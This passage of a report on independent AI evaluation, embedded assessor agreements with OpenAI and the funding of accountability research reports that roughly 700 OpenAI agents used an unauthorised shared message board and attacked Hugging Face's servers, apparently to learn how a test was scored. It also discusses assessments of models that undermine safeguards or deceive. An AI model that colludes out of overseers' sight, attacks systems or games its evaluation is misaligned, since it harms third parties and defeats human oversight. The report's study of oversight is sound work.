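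Despite the short visit, they learned things that nobody could have established from outside OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had used a shared message board without permission, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test. Hugging Face could examine the damage to its own servers, but it didn't have OpenAI's records of the agents' reasoning.

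OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day as the investigators' 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Readers could immediately compare the company's account with an outside one.

A full explanation of why the agents behaved this way would have taken much longer. In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says investigators would have to run the models themselves in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff. They would also search the training data to see how often similar incidents had happened during training. Ideally, they would remove parts of that data and see whether the behaviour changed. METR still finds narrower investigations useful because they can give the public the basic facts sooner.

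### The promise of employee-like access

Outside evaluators had mostly tested models that were nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally for months before selling it. The danger can also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model, and testing the model alone won't reveal a gap in the monitoring.

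Evaluators wanted to work inside AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let them do so with the access of an employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. But employees within a company have different levels of access, and Altman's phrase didn't specify which level evaluators would get.

Six days later, more than 100 people proposed an answer in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter to all developers of the most advanced models. They asked for at least five things.

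1. Evaluators should be independent and keep full editorial control. An AI company should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find.
2. Each company should bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
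4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, for instance by suing them. Evaluators also need funding that will continue after such findings.
5. Evaluators should get the same systems, data, tools and offices as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except for customers' sensitive data. They should be able to talk to relevant staff in private.

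The signatories included Joy Buolamwini, known for her audits of face analysis, and Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity. People who study present harms and people who worry about catastrophe evidently agree on this much. Some signatories also stood to benefit, including Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, whose organisation soon signed an agreement with OpenAI. That is a reason to read the letter as evaluators' opening position in a negotiation, but they also know best which restrictions hinder their work.

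### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Access to employees is useful only if they feel free to talk. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers and called the matter a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out. It did not publicly identify the information.

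Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said the company gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping advanced AI systems open to monitoring. The three said in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

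These accounts may describe the same events. An employee can tell an investigator something that seems necessary for the investigation, and a manager can regard that as a leak. An outsider can't judge whether the dismissal was fair without knowing what Korbak said and what the policy allowed.

Other employees don't know either, and they now have a reason to say less to an evaluator. The three researchers said they feared the way OpenAI had discussed their dismissals, inside and outside the company, would discourage open disagreement about safety. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter wouldn't have solved this, because its condition on retaliation protects evaluators but doesn't mention the employees who talk to them.

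### OpenAI's November agreements

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The agreements with Apollo and Transluce show how much one company's conditions can vary.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six people | Transluce's own staff, whom OpenAI must approve |
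| Length | Four months | Six weeks, starting in early December |
| Subject | Whether models try to undermine the people and safeguards meant to control them | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Contact with employees | Free discussion only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance | No right to interview employees among the terms Transluce lists |
| Publication | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information | One report, with redactions of non-public information and no results on internal-only models |

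If all six of Apollo Research's people work full time, they will spend about 500 working days between them, compared with at most 18 for the Hugging Face investigation. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses another condition, that the group may publicly explain the limits of its work.

Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's rules on publication in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary on the agreements. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from talking to an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so.

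This last rule is partly justified because an employee may be wrong about a system that someone else built. But it also lets OpenAI keep the most sensitive statements out of the report. For example, if an engineer says that a team ignored a warning, but OpenAI won't confirm it and no document mentions it, Apollo can publish only that it asked about something and OpenAI refused.

METR's first assignment is to look for misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned good scores. METR can take samples from versions of the model saved during the run and look for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access. METR and OpenAI agreed only provisionally to a second assessment, which would examine the monitors.

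Goodfire's role is the furthest from an independent audit. The company analyses the internal workings of AI models, and it will use its own software to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Such work is closer to second-party auditing or consultancy than to outside oversight, though it may well make OpenAI's models safer.

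Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms and limits of its access. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report.

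The biggest change from the 2025 contract excerpts is that assessors can now describe the terms they work under. OpenAI can still keep results on unreleased models private. Transluce will work with at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish anything it finds about that model.

The agreements meet only some of the conditions in the open letter. OpenAI brought in several organisations with different expertise, and Transluce keeps editorial control and can reach a committee of the board. But the letter would allow redactions only for a few stated purposes, while Transluce's agreement covers "other non-public information", which could include almost anything it learns inside OpenAI. Transluce also writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

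### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, thought the assessors' access was very narrow. She told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee without advance approval contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so employees can't use this route to raise a concern without OpenAI's knowledge.

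Von Arx also objected that no assessor could read employees' messages on OpenAI's internal Slack. Formal documents usually record what a team decided, but messages may also show who disagreed and what they were worried about.

OpenAI could reasonably refuse to share every message with an assessor, since many will concern employees' private lives or commercial plans unrelated to safety. That objection is weaker if an assessor studying one training run asks only for the channels where people discussed that run, with personal matters removed.

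After the announcement, Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly withdrawing. He has a personal dispute with the company, but he has also worked with outside evaluators as an insider. Mowshowitz viewed the promise similarly, though he welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily. He added that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

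OpenAI replied to NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can ask the company to confirm things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

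The point about standards is only partly right, because the AI Evaluator Forum had already published one, AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document its working conditions. But AEF-1 comes from evaluators, and OpenAI is right that the industry has little experience with outsiders working inside a company for months, so a short first trial is a sensible way to find problems. Transluce expects a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, though the two sides haven't settled the details. If the restrictions are still the same then, it will be much harder to explain them as caution.

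Transluce isn't being paid, but it needs OpenAI's consent for the planned follow-up, which would give any evaluator a reason to avoid a quarrel. Transluce has promised to publish refused requests, which makes it harder to give in quietly.

By early December, Alex Meinke, head of research at Apollo, one of the assessors, was already complaining publicly that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale thought this might leave Apollo unable to reach a firm conclusion. The two sides may have understood the agreement's scope differently, so the complaint doesn't establish that OpenAI broke it. But it does show why it is useful for assessors to be allowed to discuss the terms, which the 2025 confidentiality clause would have made risky.

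### Access is not evidence

In September, just after the companies made their promises, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), an article on how to make such evaluations produce useful results. The title is a good warning against treating an evaluator's presence at a company as proof that its models are safe. Access gives an evaluator the chance to collect evidence, but whether they get any depends on what they test and whether the result could have gone against the company.

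Apollo's assignment is a good example because OpenAI set it out as four claims that could turn out to be false. One is that its models have not tried to undermine their safeguards during internal use. Suppose that a model does this in one of every 10,000 work sessions, and Apollo examines 3,000 sessions chosen at random. The chance that the sample includes even one such session is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

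So Apollo would probably see nothing wrong, and a report that it had found no attempts would be accurate but not very reassuring. With 30,000 sessions, the chance of seeing at least one attempt rises to about 95%. Both figures assume that Apollo recognises an attempt when it sees one, and that OpenAI doesn't choose the sessions. If Apollo saw only sessions that OpenAI's monitors had already flagged, it would learn little about the attempts those monitors miss.

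The scope of access therefore limits which claims an evaluator can support. Records from one part of one model's training might show whether that part rewarded bad behaviour, but they can't show how the AI agents used by OpenAI's employees behaved across the company. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators have too little access or too few resources, or if companies ignore their findings when deciding what to build.

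Experiments by Goyal and colleagues showed that more access helps with some questions more than others. But outsiders can hardly study how a company trains and supervises its unreleased models without its permission. In November 2026, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. NPR reported that the report raised concerns about how close leading companies were to having AI build more powerful AI by itself. A customer with an ordinary account could not have measured this speedup.

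Evaluators can therefore be right to accept restrictions if they describe them and don't claim more than they could check. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models probably harms the public most. Anyone with an account can test a released model and challenge what Transluce or OpenAI says about it, much as Bagchi and colleagues challenged the Meta study. If Transluce finds that an internal model deceives its users, the board committee will receive the finding, but Transluce can't tell anyone else.

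## Who pays for accountability research

Transluce isn't charging OpenAI for its assessment, so other people are paying its staff. Most accountability research needs outside money because the people who would benefit from an audit, such as welfare claimants and job applicants, can rarely commission one. Grants and donations provide this money. These are typical terms for them, though individual agreements differ.

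| Type of money | Usual length | What the giver can normally ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation grant for a project | One to three years | The agreed work, with reports on progress and spending |
| Public research grant | Three to five years | Progress reports, open publication and a plan for storing data |
| Company gift to a university | One payment, often meant to last a year | Nothing formal, though the company can decline to give again |
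| Company research contract | The length of the project | Agreed results, and often a look at papers before publication |
| Unrestricted personal donation | One payment, sometimes repeated | Nothing, since the recipient can spend it on any of its work |

### Foundations and the Trinity lab

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin started in November 2024 with a grant of nearly €1.5 million. Silicon Republic's *An expert group to keep AI accountable launched at Trinity* (2024) lists the funders as the AI Collaborative, Luminate and the MacArthur Foundation. The AI Collaborative and Luminate are both part of the Omidyar Group, which spends the fortune Pierre Omidyar made by founding eBay. The MacArthur Foundation reports giving the lab $400,000 since 2024, or about €380,000 at the exchange rate of the time, so the two Omidyar organisations probably supplied at least three quarters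 of the launch money.

In June 2025 the lab won another €199,978 from the European AI & Society Fund, which pools money from several foundations, and whose contributors have included Luminate and Ford. According to ADAPT Research Ireland Centre's *AI Accountability Lab Awarded €199,978 Grant to Advance Justice-Oriented AI Auditing* (2025), the money pays for an audit framework that combines computational methods, theories of justice and existing regulation. Because it is a project grant, the lab can't simply spend it on an urgent investigation of something else. The fund awarded only 15 grants from more than 300 proposals.

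These two grants come to about €1.7 million. If each of the lab's nine core members cost €75,000 a year (a guess, for illustration), the money would last about two and a half years. A lab director in that position has to seek new funding long before the current grants run out, usually from the same few foundations.

Foundations rarely have a say in a study's conclusions, but they decide which subjects to support. US law also stops private foundations from earmarking grants for lobbying, so a group that wants to use its audit to campaign for a new law may need other funding for the campaign.

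In October 2025, ten American foundations, including MacArthur, Ford, Mozilla and Omidyar Network, made the largest recent pledge, committing $500 million over five years to an initiative called Humanity AI. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists five priorities: democracy, education, culture, work and security. Each member must make grants in at least one of them, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025).

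A foundation could therefore meet its commitment by helping artists or schools, without funding any audits. Most of the money will go through the members' own programmes. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes the first awards from the shared fund, made in May 2026. Twelve organisations were awarded $8 million in total, and another $10 million was set aside for an open call. One grant of $500,000 went to the Partnership on AI, whose members include technology companies as well as charities and universities.

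Some of the members' own grants reach organisations that study AI's effects. MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* includes $2 million for the AI Now Institute and $2 million for Brookings. AI Now's grant is for expanding its national security work, so it may not pay for more tests of products that people use.

### Google's money at Mozilla

The Mozilla Foundation paid for two large audits of YouTube, and it has offered grants of up to $50,000 to people building open-source audit tools. Google, which owns YouTube, supplies most of Mozilla's income. It pays the Mozilla Corporation, the foundation's commercial subsidiary, for searches people make in the Firefox browser, and the corporation pays royalties to the foundation.

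In 2023 the foundation received $18.6 million in royalties from the corporation and other Mozilla companies, and $7.8 million in donations and grants, according to Mozilla. Eric Muhlheim, Mozilla's chief financial officer, testified in May 2025 that about 85% of revenue came from Google, as reported in Nerdschalk's *85% of Mozilla’s Revenue at Risk!*. If 85% of the royalties also came from Google, then Google indirectly supplied about $15.8 million, or 60%, of the foundation's combined $26.4 million from royalties, donations and grants. This is a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different years and the corporation doesn't have to pass on each source of income in proportion.

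Google has no contractual say in what the Mozilla Foundation investigates. Its influence would come from its search deal with Mozilla, which neither side can easily give up. Mozilla made Yahoo the default search engine in Firefox from 2014 to 2017, and found that some users switched back to Google while others stopped using the browser.

This dependence gives Mozilla a stake in how courts treat Google. In August 2026 it warned that it might have to "exit the browser and browser engine markets" if Google could no longer pay it, according to MediaPost's *Tougher Google Antitrust Penalties Would Threaten Firefox, Mozilla Warns* (2026). Mozilla, a charity that criticises the concentration of power in technology, was thus opposing a ban on these payments, one of the proposed remedies for Google's search monopoly. Its argument is reasonable, since Firefox is among the few browsers not built on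 Google's or Apple's technology, and losing it would reduce competition. But the ban would also have cost Mozilla most of its income, so an outsider can't tell how much each consideration influenced its position.

Mozilla's latest figures show $658.5 million in Firefox-related income for 2024 and reserves of about $1.4 billion. It has put $125 million into philanthropic programmes since 2020, or more than $20 million a year. Its organisations together plan to spend about $650 million in 2026, 80% of it on products such as Firefox. The other 20% covers AI products, start-up investments, grants and fellowships, so audits get at most a small part of it.

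The foundation laid off about 36 of up to 120 staff in November 2024 and blamed a "relentless onslaught of change", according to TechRadar's *Mozilla Foundation lays off 30% of staff, ends advocacy work*. Mozilla as a whole still had these reserves, so the cuts were at least partly a choice about priorities. But $1.4 billion would cover only about two years of the whole group's spending if Google stopped paying, which is a reason to be careful with it.

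### Public grants and the US cuts

A public research agency normally asks other academics to judge proposals, and the companies under study have no part in the decision. Public money also tends to last longer than a foundation grant. It is available in Europe as well as the US. For example, Research Ireland's *Global influence in the mission for accountability in AI* lists the UK's science and technology department among the partners in Abeba Birhane's work, alongside her foundation funders.

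Governments can change their funding priorities, however, sometimes after a project has started. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the academic computer science in the US, began cancelling grants that it said no longer fitted its priorities. It singled out work on diversity and misinformation, and cancelled more than 1,000 grants within weeks. A federal court later ordered it to restore many of those at the University of California.

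The NSF also made 25% fewer new research awards in 2025, according to SciPinion's *The State of Science Funding in 2026*. The National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, made 8.6% fewer. Congress has so far rejected the administration's proposed cuts for 2026, but the White House has delayed releasing approved funds to several agencies and wants further cuts in 2027.

The drop in awards partly reflects a change in how agencies pay. Suppose an agency spends $9 million a year on three-year projects that cost $900,000 each. If it pays in yearly instalments of $300,000, it supports 30 projects at a time and starts ten new ones each year. If it switches to paying the full amount at the start, it still owes $6 million that year to the 20 projects already running, and the remaining $3 million covers only three new ones. By the third year it has paid off the old projects and can start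 ten again. So a 25% fall in new awards doesn't mean that funding has fallen by 25%, although researchers who apply during the switch are less likely to get an award.

These figures cover all of science, and AI audits may have done better or worse than average. Figures on cancelled grants also leave out researchers who never applied. In a US survey by Ithaka S+R (2026), 20% of respondents said they had avoided certain research topics because of state laws and policies. The share was 29% in states with laws on "divisive concepts", which restrict how institutions teach about subjects such as race and sex. Researchers who study discrimination by algorithms have reason to worry about such laws.

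### Company gifts and joint programmes

Companies fund academics through both contracts and gifts. Google's Research Scholar programme, for example, has offered early-career professors unrestricted gifts of up to $60,000. A professor who accepts one owes Google no particular result, but $60,000 funds a doctoral student for about a year, and the professor may want to stay on good terms with Google because the student will need more funding after that.

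Funding research can also help the company that pays for it. Tech Transparency Project's *Google Academics Inc* (2017) accused Google of paying scholars millions of dollars to produce hundreds of papers that supported its policy interests. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, had cited one paper in written answers to Congress to show that Google wasn't a monopoly, without mentioning that Google had paid for it. Some of the academics the group named objected that their link to Google's money was indirect or unrelated to the papers in question. Oracle, which was fighting Google in court, had acknowledged in 2016 that it was paying for the group's research on Google.

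A joint programme puts a public agency between the company and the researchers. In March 2019, two months after publicly disputing Raji and Buolamwini's audit of its face-analysis product, Amazon agreed with the NSF to fund research on fairness in AI, with each contributing up to $10 million over three years. Researchers could apply for grants of $750,000 to $1.25 million for up to three years, far more than a typical company gift.

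The NSF ran the peer review and Amazon had no role in choosing the winners, so the company could not reward its friends or punish a known critic. But Amazon had helped choose fairness as the subject. A programme on fairness attracts proposals for making systems treat groups more equally, and is less likely to attract a study of whether police should use face recognition at all. A purely public programme could have the same gap. Some of the money also went to projects that the NSF might not otherwise have been able to afford.

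### Fortunes made in AI

Some of the newest funding comes from people who made their money building AI. Transluce discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that Anthropic employees supplied 32% of its revenue in 2025 and OpenAI employees another 6%, all as unrestricted donations from their personal holdings. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves, and by early November 2026 it had carried out no paid evaluations.

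The 38% total probably understates how much of Transluce's funding comes from the AI industry's success, because it counts only people who worked for a developer when they donated. It would exclude an outside investor, or an engineer who left Anthropic in January with valuable shares and donated in February. The definition is still sensible for finding donors whose employer might care about a result, and few other evaluators publish comparable figures.

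Transluce's first embedded assessment is of OpenAI, while most of its disclosed developer-linked money came from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. A skeptic might suspect it of going easy on Anthropic or being too hard on OpenAI. The donors attached no conditions, so any pressure would have to come from Transluce's hope that they will give again.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a much larger funder of research on catastrophic risk. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and was later an early investor in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving granted $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit without a commercial arm. It has since funded many groups that study or test advanced models, including Redwood Research, which received more than $20 million between 2021 and 2023. Its grants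 typically last one to three years, and many pay for an organisation's general work, so the recipient can change its research plans.

Donors with ties to both AI developers and the bodies that assess them can raise concerns about conflicts of interest, even when a body seems far from the industry. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that a United Nations AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which the panel had assessed. A donor who financed a company years ago doesn't necessarily want it to be assessed favourably today, but readers of the panel's work had good reason to want to know about the financing.

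The OpenAI Foundation may eventually outspend all of these funders. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion. It initially committed $25 billion to health research and to protecting society from AI risks, 50 times what the Humanity AI foundations have pledged. Even 1% of that would provide $250 million for outside research on AI's harms. Because the foundation also controls OpenAI, Transluce's policy treats money from it as money from a developer.

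### Is money leaving research on present harms?

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed its members for *State of Independent Technology Research 2026* (2026), which argues that this kind of wealth is distorting the field. The coalition says that grants are becoming scarce for work on immediate problems such as biased decisions, criminal profiling and disinformation. It also says that funders close to Silicon Valley increasingly dominate, and that they prefer work on "far-flung existential harms".

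The survey doesn't measure the shift in funding. The coalition's announcement on 27 October includes researchers' descriptions of their experience of it, but no amounts. The coalition reported that 72% of surveyed AI researchers called developers' lack of transparency a major barrier, and that 55% said their personal safety was getting worse. It didn't say how many people answered. With 100 replies, the 72% would have a margin of error of about nine points, assuming the respondents were typical.

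*Independent tech researchers are under pressure*, an article from CAAD, a group that campaigns against climate disinformation, reports that 85% of respondents to the coalition's 2025 survey named a lack of resources as their biggest challenge. The coalition's own announcement of that survey, posted through ICA, an association of communication scholars, already described a "funding collapse". The 2026 announcement has no matching percentage, so the two surveys can't show whether the shortage has got worse. The coalition also has an interest in the answer, because it is looking for donors itself and its members don't take money from large technology companies.

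The available grant figures support some of its claims. One funder gave Redwood Research alone more than ten times the known total of the Trinity lab's two grants. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy also invited proposals for technical work on AI safety and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. The European fund's whole programme totalled €4 million for 15 organisations.

A funding gap between work on catastrophic risk and work on present-day concerns doesn't show that money has moved from one to the other. Open Philanthropy was funding work on catastrophic risk long before 2025, and much of the new money comes from people who weren't rich a few years ago. Meanwhile, Humanity AI has promised an average of $100 million a year for present-day concerns, so funding for that work isn't disappearing. That figure overstates the funding for accountability research, since it includes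 culture and education and perhaps some grants that the foundations would have made anyway. A fair test would sort all of the same funders' AI grants by subject and compare the totals for, say, 2022 and 2026.

Such a test would need a category for work that fits both descriptions. Transluce, for example, has studied both deceptive models and chatbots' answers to suicidal users. The coalition's claim that money is "flooding" towards AI sentience needs separate evidence, because research on whether a model can feel has little to do with testing whether it is dangerous.

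Philanthropists also spend heavily on building AI tools, and that spending competes with accountability research for money. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, the Gates Foundation, Ballmer Group and other funders said in July 2025 that they would spend $1 billion over 15 years on tools for public defenders, parole officers and social workers, and some of those tools may well need an audit later.

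MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, explained its funding by saying the stakes were too high to leave decisions to "a handful of companies and leaders within them". *Who Controls AI?*, from Siegel Family Endowment, another Humanity AI member, argues that the communities most affected by AI should have the greatest say in its future. Coefficient Giving instead looks for problems that are large, neglected by other donors and possible to solve, and it counts catastrophic risk from AI among them.

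Fear may explain part of the shortage better than any of these reasons. According to the coalition, US foundations worry that the Trump administration will sue or otherwise target them if they fund research on disinformation or discrimination. A foundation that holds back for this reason hasn't decided that existential risk matters more. It already believes that AI is causing harm now, so evidence of that harm won't persuade it to resume funding while it is worried about legal costs.

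## Whether funding affects findings and credibility

A foundation that stops funding research on discrimination affects which studies exist, even if it doesn't alter the content of any study. Money can also influence how researchers design a study, what they publish, whether they keep their jobs and whether readers believe their results. Each kind of influence would leave different evidence.

| What money could affect | How | Evidence that would reveal it |
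|---|---|---|
| Which questions get asked | Funders pay for some subjects and neglect others | A comparison of topics with and without a funder's money, or before and after a grant |
| How researchers design a study | They choose a test the product is likely to pass | Several teams with different funders testing the same system |
| What they publish | They delay, soften or drop unwelcome results | A public register of planned studies, to compare with the published ones |
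| Who gets and keeps a job | Institutions avoid people who annoy a donor | Internal records of why someone left, and of how the institution treated similar people |
| How readers judge the result | They distrust a sound study or trust a weak one | An experiment that shows readers the same study with different funders |

Tobacco companies relied heavily on choosing which research questions to fund. By 1986 their research council had spent more than $130 million on outside scientists, who produced nearly 2,600 papers. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) reports that most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. The lawyers who controlled the grants rejected proposals that acknowledged nicotine is addictive, but the industry funded research into whether keeping pet birds caused lung cancer. Many of the studies may have been sound. The companies'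 motive for funding them became public only when lawsuits forced the companies to release documents.

Companies can also control the data. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 company-sponsored trials published in *The Lancet* in 2008 and 2009. The academic authors entered the data themselves, without the sponsor or a contract research firm, in only one trial. Meta's 2020 election studies had a similar weakness, since only the company's employees could work with the raw data. The academics would have had trouble noticing if someone had altered the numbers, though this doesn't prove that anyone did.

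In a 2012 study, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials and varied the stated funder at random. The doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug if the stated funder was a company than if it was a public agency. This was true of rigorous trials as well as sloppy ones. Company funding can therefore reduce a study's credibility even if it had no effect on the result.

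### The evidence from medicine

The best-tested comparison is between drug trials with and without company money. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that this comparison is possible because most trial reports declare their funding and trials in the same area are often similar enough to combine.

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) reviewed 75 papers comparing manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the manufacturer's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. For side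 effects, they had only four papers and couldn't tell whether there was a difference.

The reviewers applied standard checks for bias, such as how a study assigned patients to treatments, and found no difference between sponsored and other studies on most of them. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who got which treatment. The checks therefore missed whatever caused the gap. For instance, a company could compare its drug with too low a dose of a rival drug, and the trial could still pass every check.

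Companies may pay mainly for trials of drugs that have already done well in earlier tests, which would be an innocent reason for more of their trials to succeed. But the conclusions of sponsored studies also matched the results less often (a ratio of 0.83), and a drug's promise doesn't explain why researchers would describe their own results too generously. The reviewers concluded that sponsorship leads to more favourable findings. That is the most likely explanation, though a comparison without random assignment can't prove it.

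The size of the effect may also depend on the company's share of the funding. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena et al., 2023) found results that favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials with only industry funding and 80% of those with mixed funding. Both figures are probably higher than for trials in general, because successful treatments attract more citations.

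### Company money in computer science

There is no comparable body of evidence on AI audits, partly because researchers have mostly counted financial ties instead of comparing results. Abdalla and Abdalla looked up the research professors in computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had at some point won a grant or award from a large technology company.

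Another 118 professors hadn't published enough information to classify. The overall share would be 29% if none of them had taken company money and 73% if all of them had. The four universities are among the richest and best connected, so the figures don't describe computer science in general, as Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge.

The share was 58% both among professors who had published at least one paper on AI ethics since 2015 (19 of 33) and among all the professors who worked on AI (48 of 83). Companies may therefore have wanted to fund AI research of any kind, rather than to court their potential critics.

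When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted doctoral funding and past jobs, including internships, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers had a tie. This is good evidence that such ties are normal at these universities, but it can't be used to measure their effect because only one researcher without a tie is left for comparison. Abdalla and Abdalla don't accuse anyone of dishonesty, and say they can't prove that the companies intended to influence academics. They think repeated contact with a company gradually makes researchers more likely to see problems as the company does. That is plausible, but testing it would require comparing what the professors wrote before and after they received the money.

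### Undisclosed ties in social media research

In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked how often researchers disclose their ties to industry. They collected 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They then searched public records to see whether each of the 1,210 authors had received funding from, collaborated with or worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They counted a paper as having industry ties if any author had such a connection within the journal's disclosure period of three to five years.

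By this definition, 49% of the papers had a tie, but only 20% mentioned one anywhere. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

The study is stronger evidence of poor disclosure than of company control, because it defines "tie" broadly. The most common tie was past collaboration, and an academic who once wrote a paper with a Google employee counts as well as one who took Google's money. A Microsoft grant counts even if the paper is about the platform X. A paper also needs only one author with a tie to qualify, so papers by large teams are likely to. Only 21% of individual authors had any tie, but a random group of five would have a 69% chance (1 − 0.79⁵) of including at least one who did.

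It probably also misses many ties. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of journal editors, they found that public data revealed only 14% of the years in which a company funded the editors. About a third of the papers with an academic editor were handled by someone with a recent tie. They estimate that about 80% of the papers had an author, editor or reviewer with a tie. This is their least certain figure, because it relies on 82 reviewers who agreed to let journals name them and who may not be typical.

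The ties were more common in papers on why people share misinformation than in papers on how platforms work. That pattern would fit companies steering attention from their products to their users, but it would also fit companies picking researchers who already studied users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say their data can't distinguish the two. Even if companies only picked such researchers and no scientist changed course, the public still ends up knowing less about the platforms.

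Bak-Coleman and colleagues didn't test whether papers with ties to the companies reached conclusions more favorable to them. They also withheld their dataset because it would identify individuals, so outsiders can't check how they classified anyone. Their own disclosures show how hard it is to avoid these companies. West had worked on a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018, and Google had paid for his and another author's accommodation at a conference.

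### What a direct test would need

A tie gives a company an opportunity to influence a researcher, but finding out whether it did requires comparing results. For example, IBM counted only high-confidence answers when it tested its own face-analysis product, and reported far fewer errors than Raji and Buolamwini had found. Both results could be correct, but the method IBM chose made its product look better.

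One pair of tests can't show how common this is. Suppose company-funded audits favoured the product 63.5% of the time and other audits 50%, the same ratio that Cochrane found for drugs. For an 80% chance of detecting that gap, the number of audits needed in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.635 × 0.365] / (0.635 − 0.5)² ≈ 207

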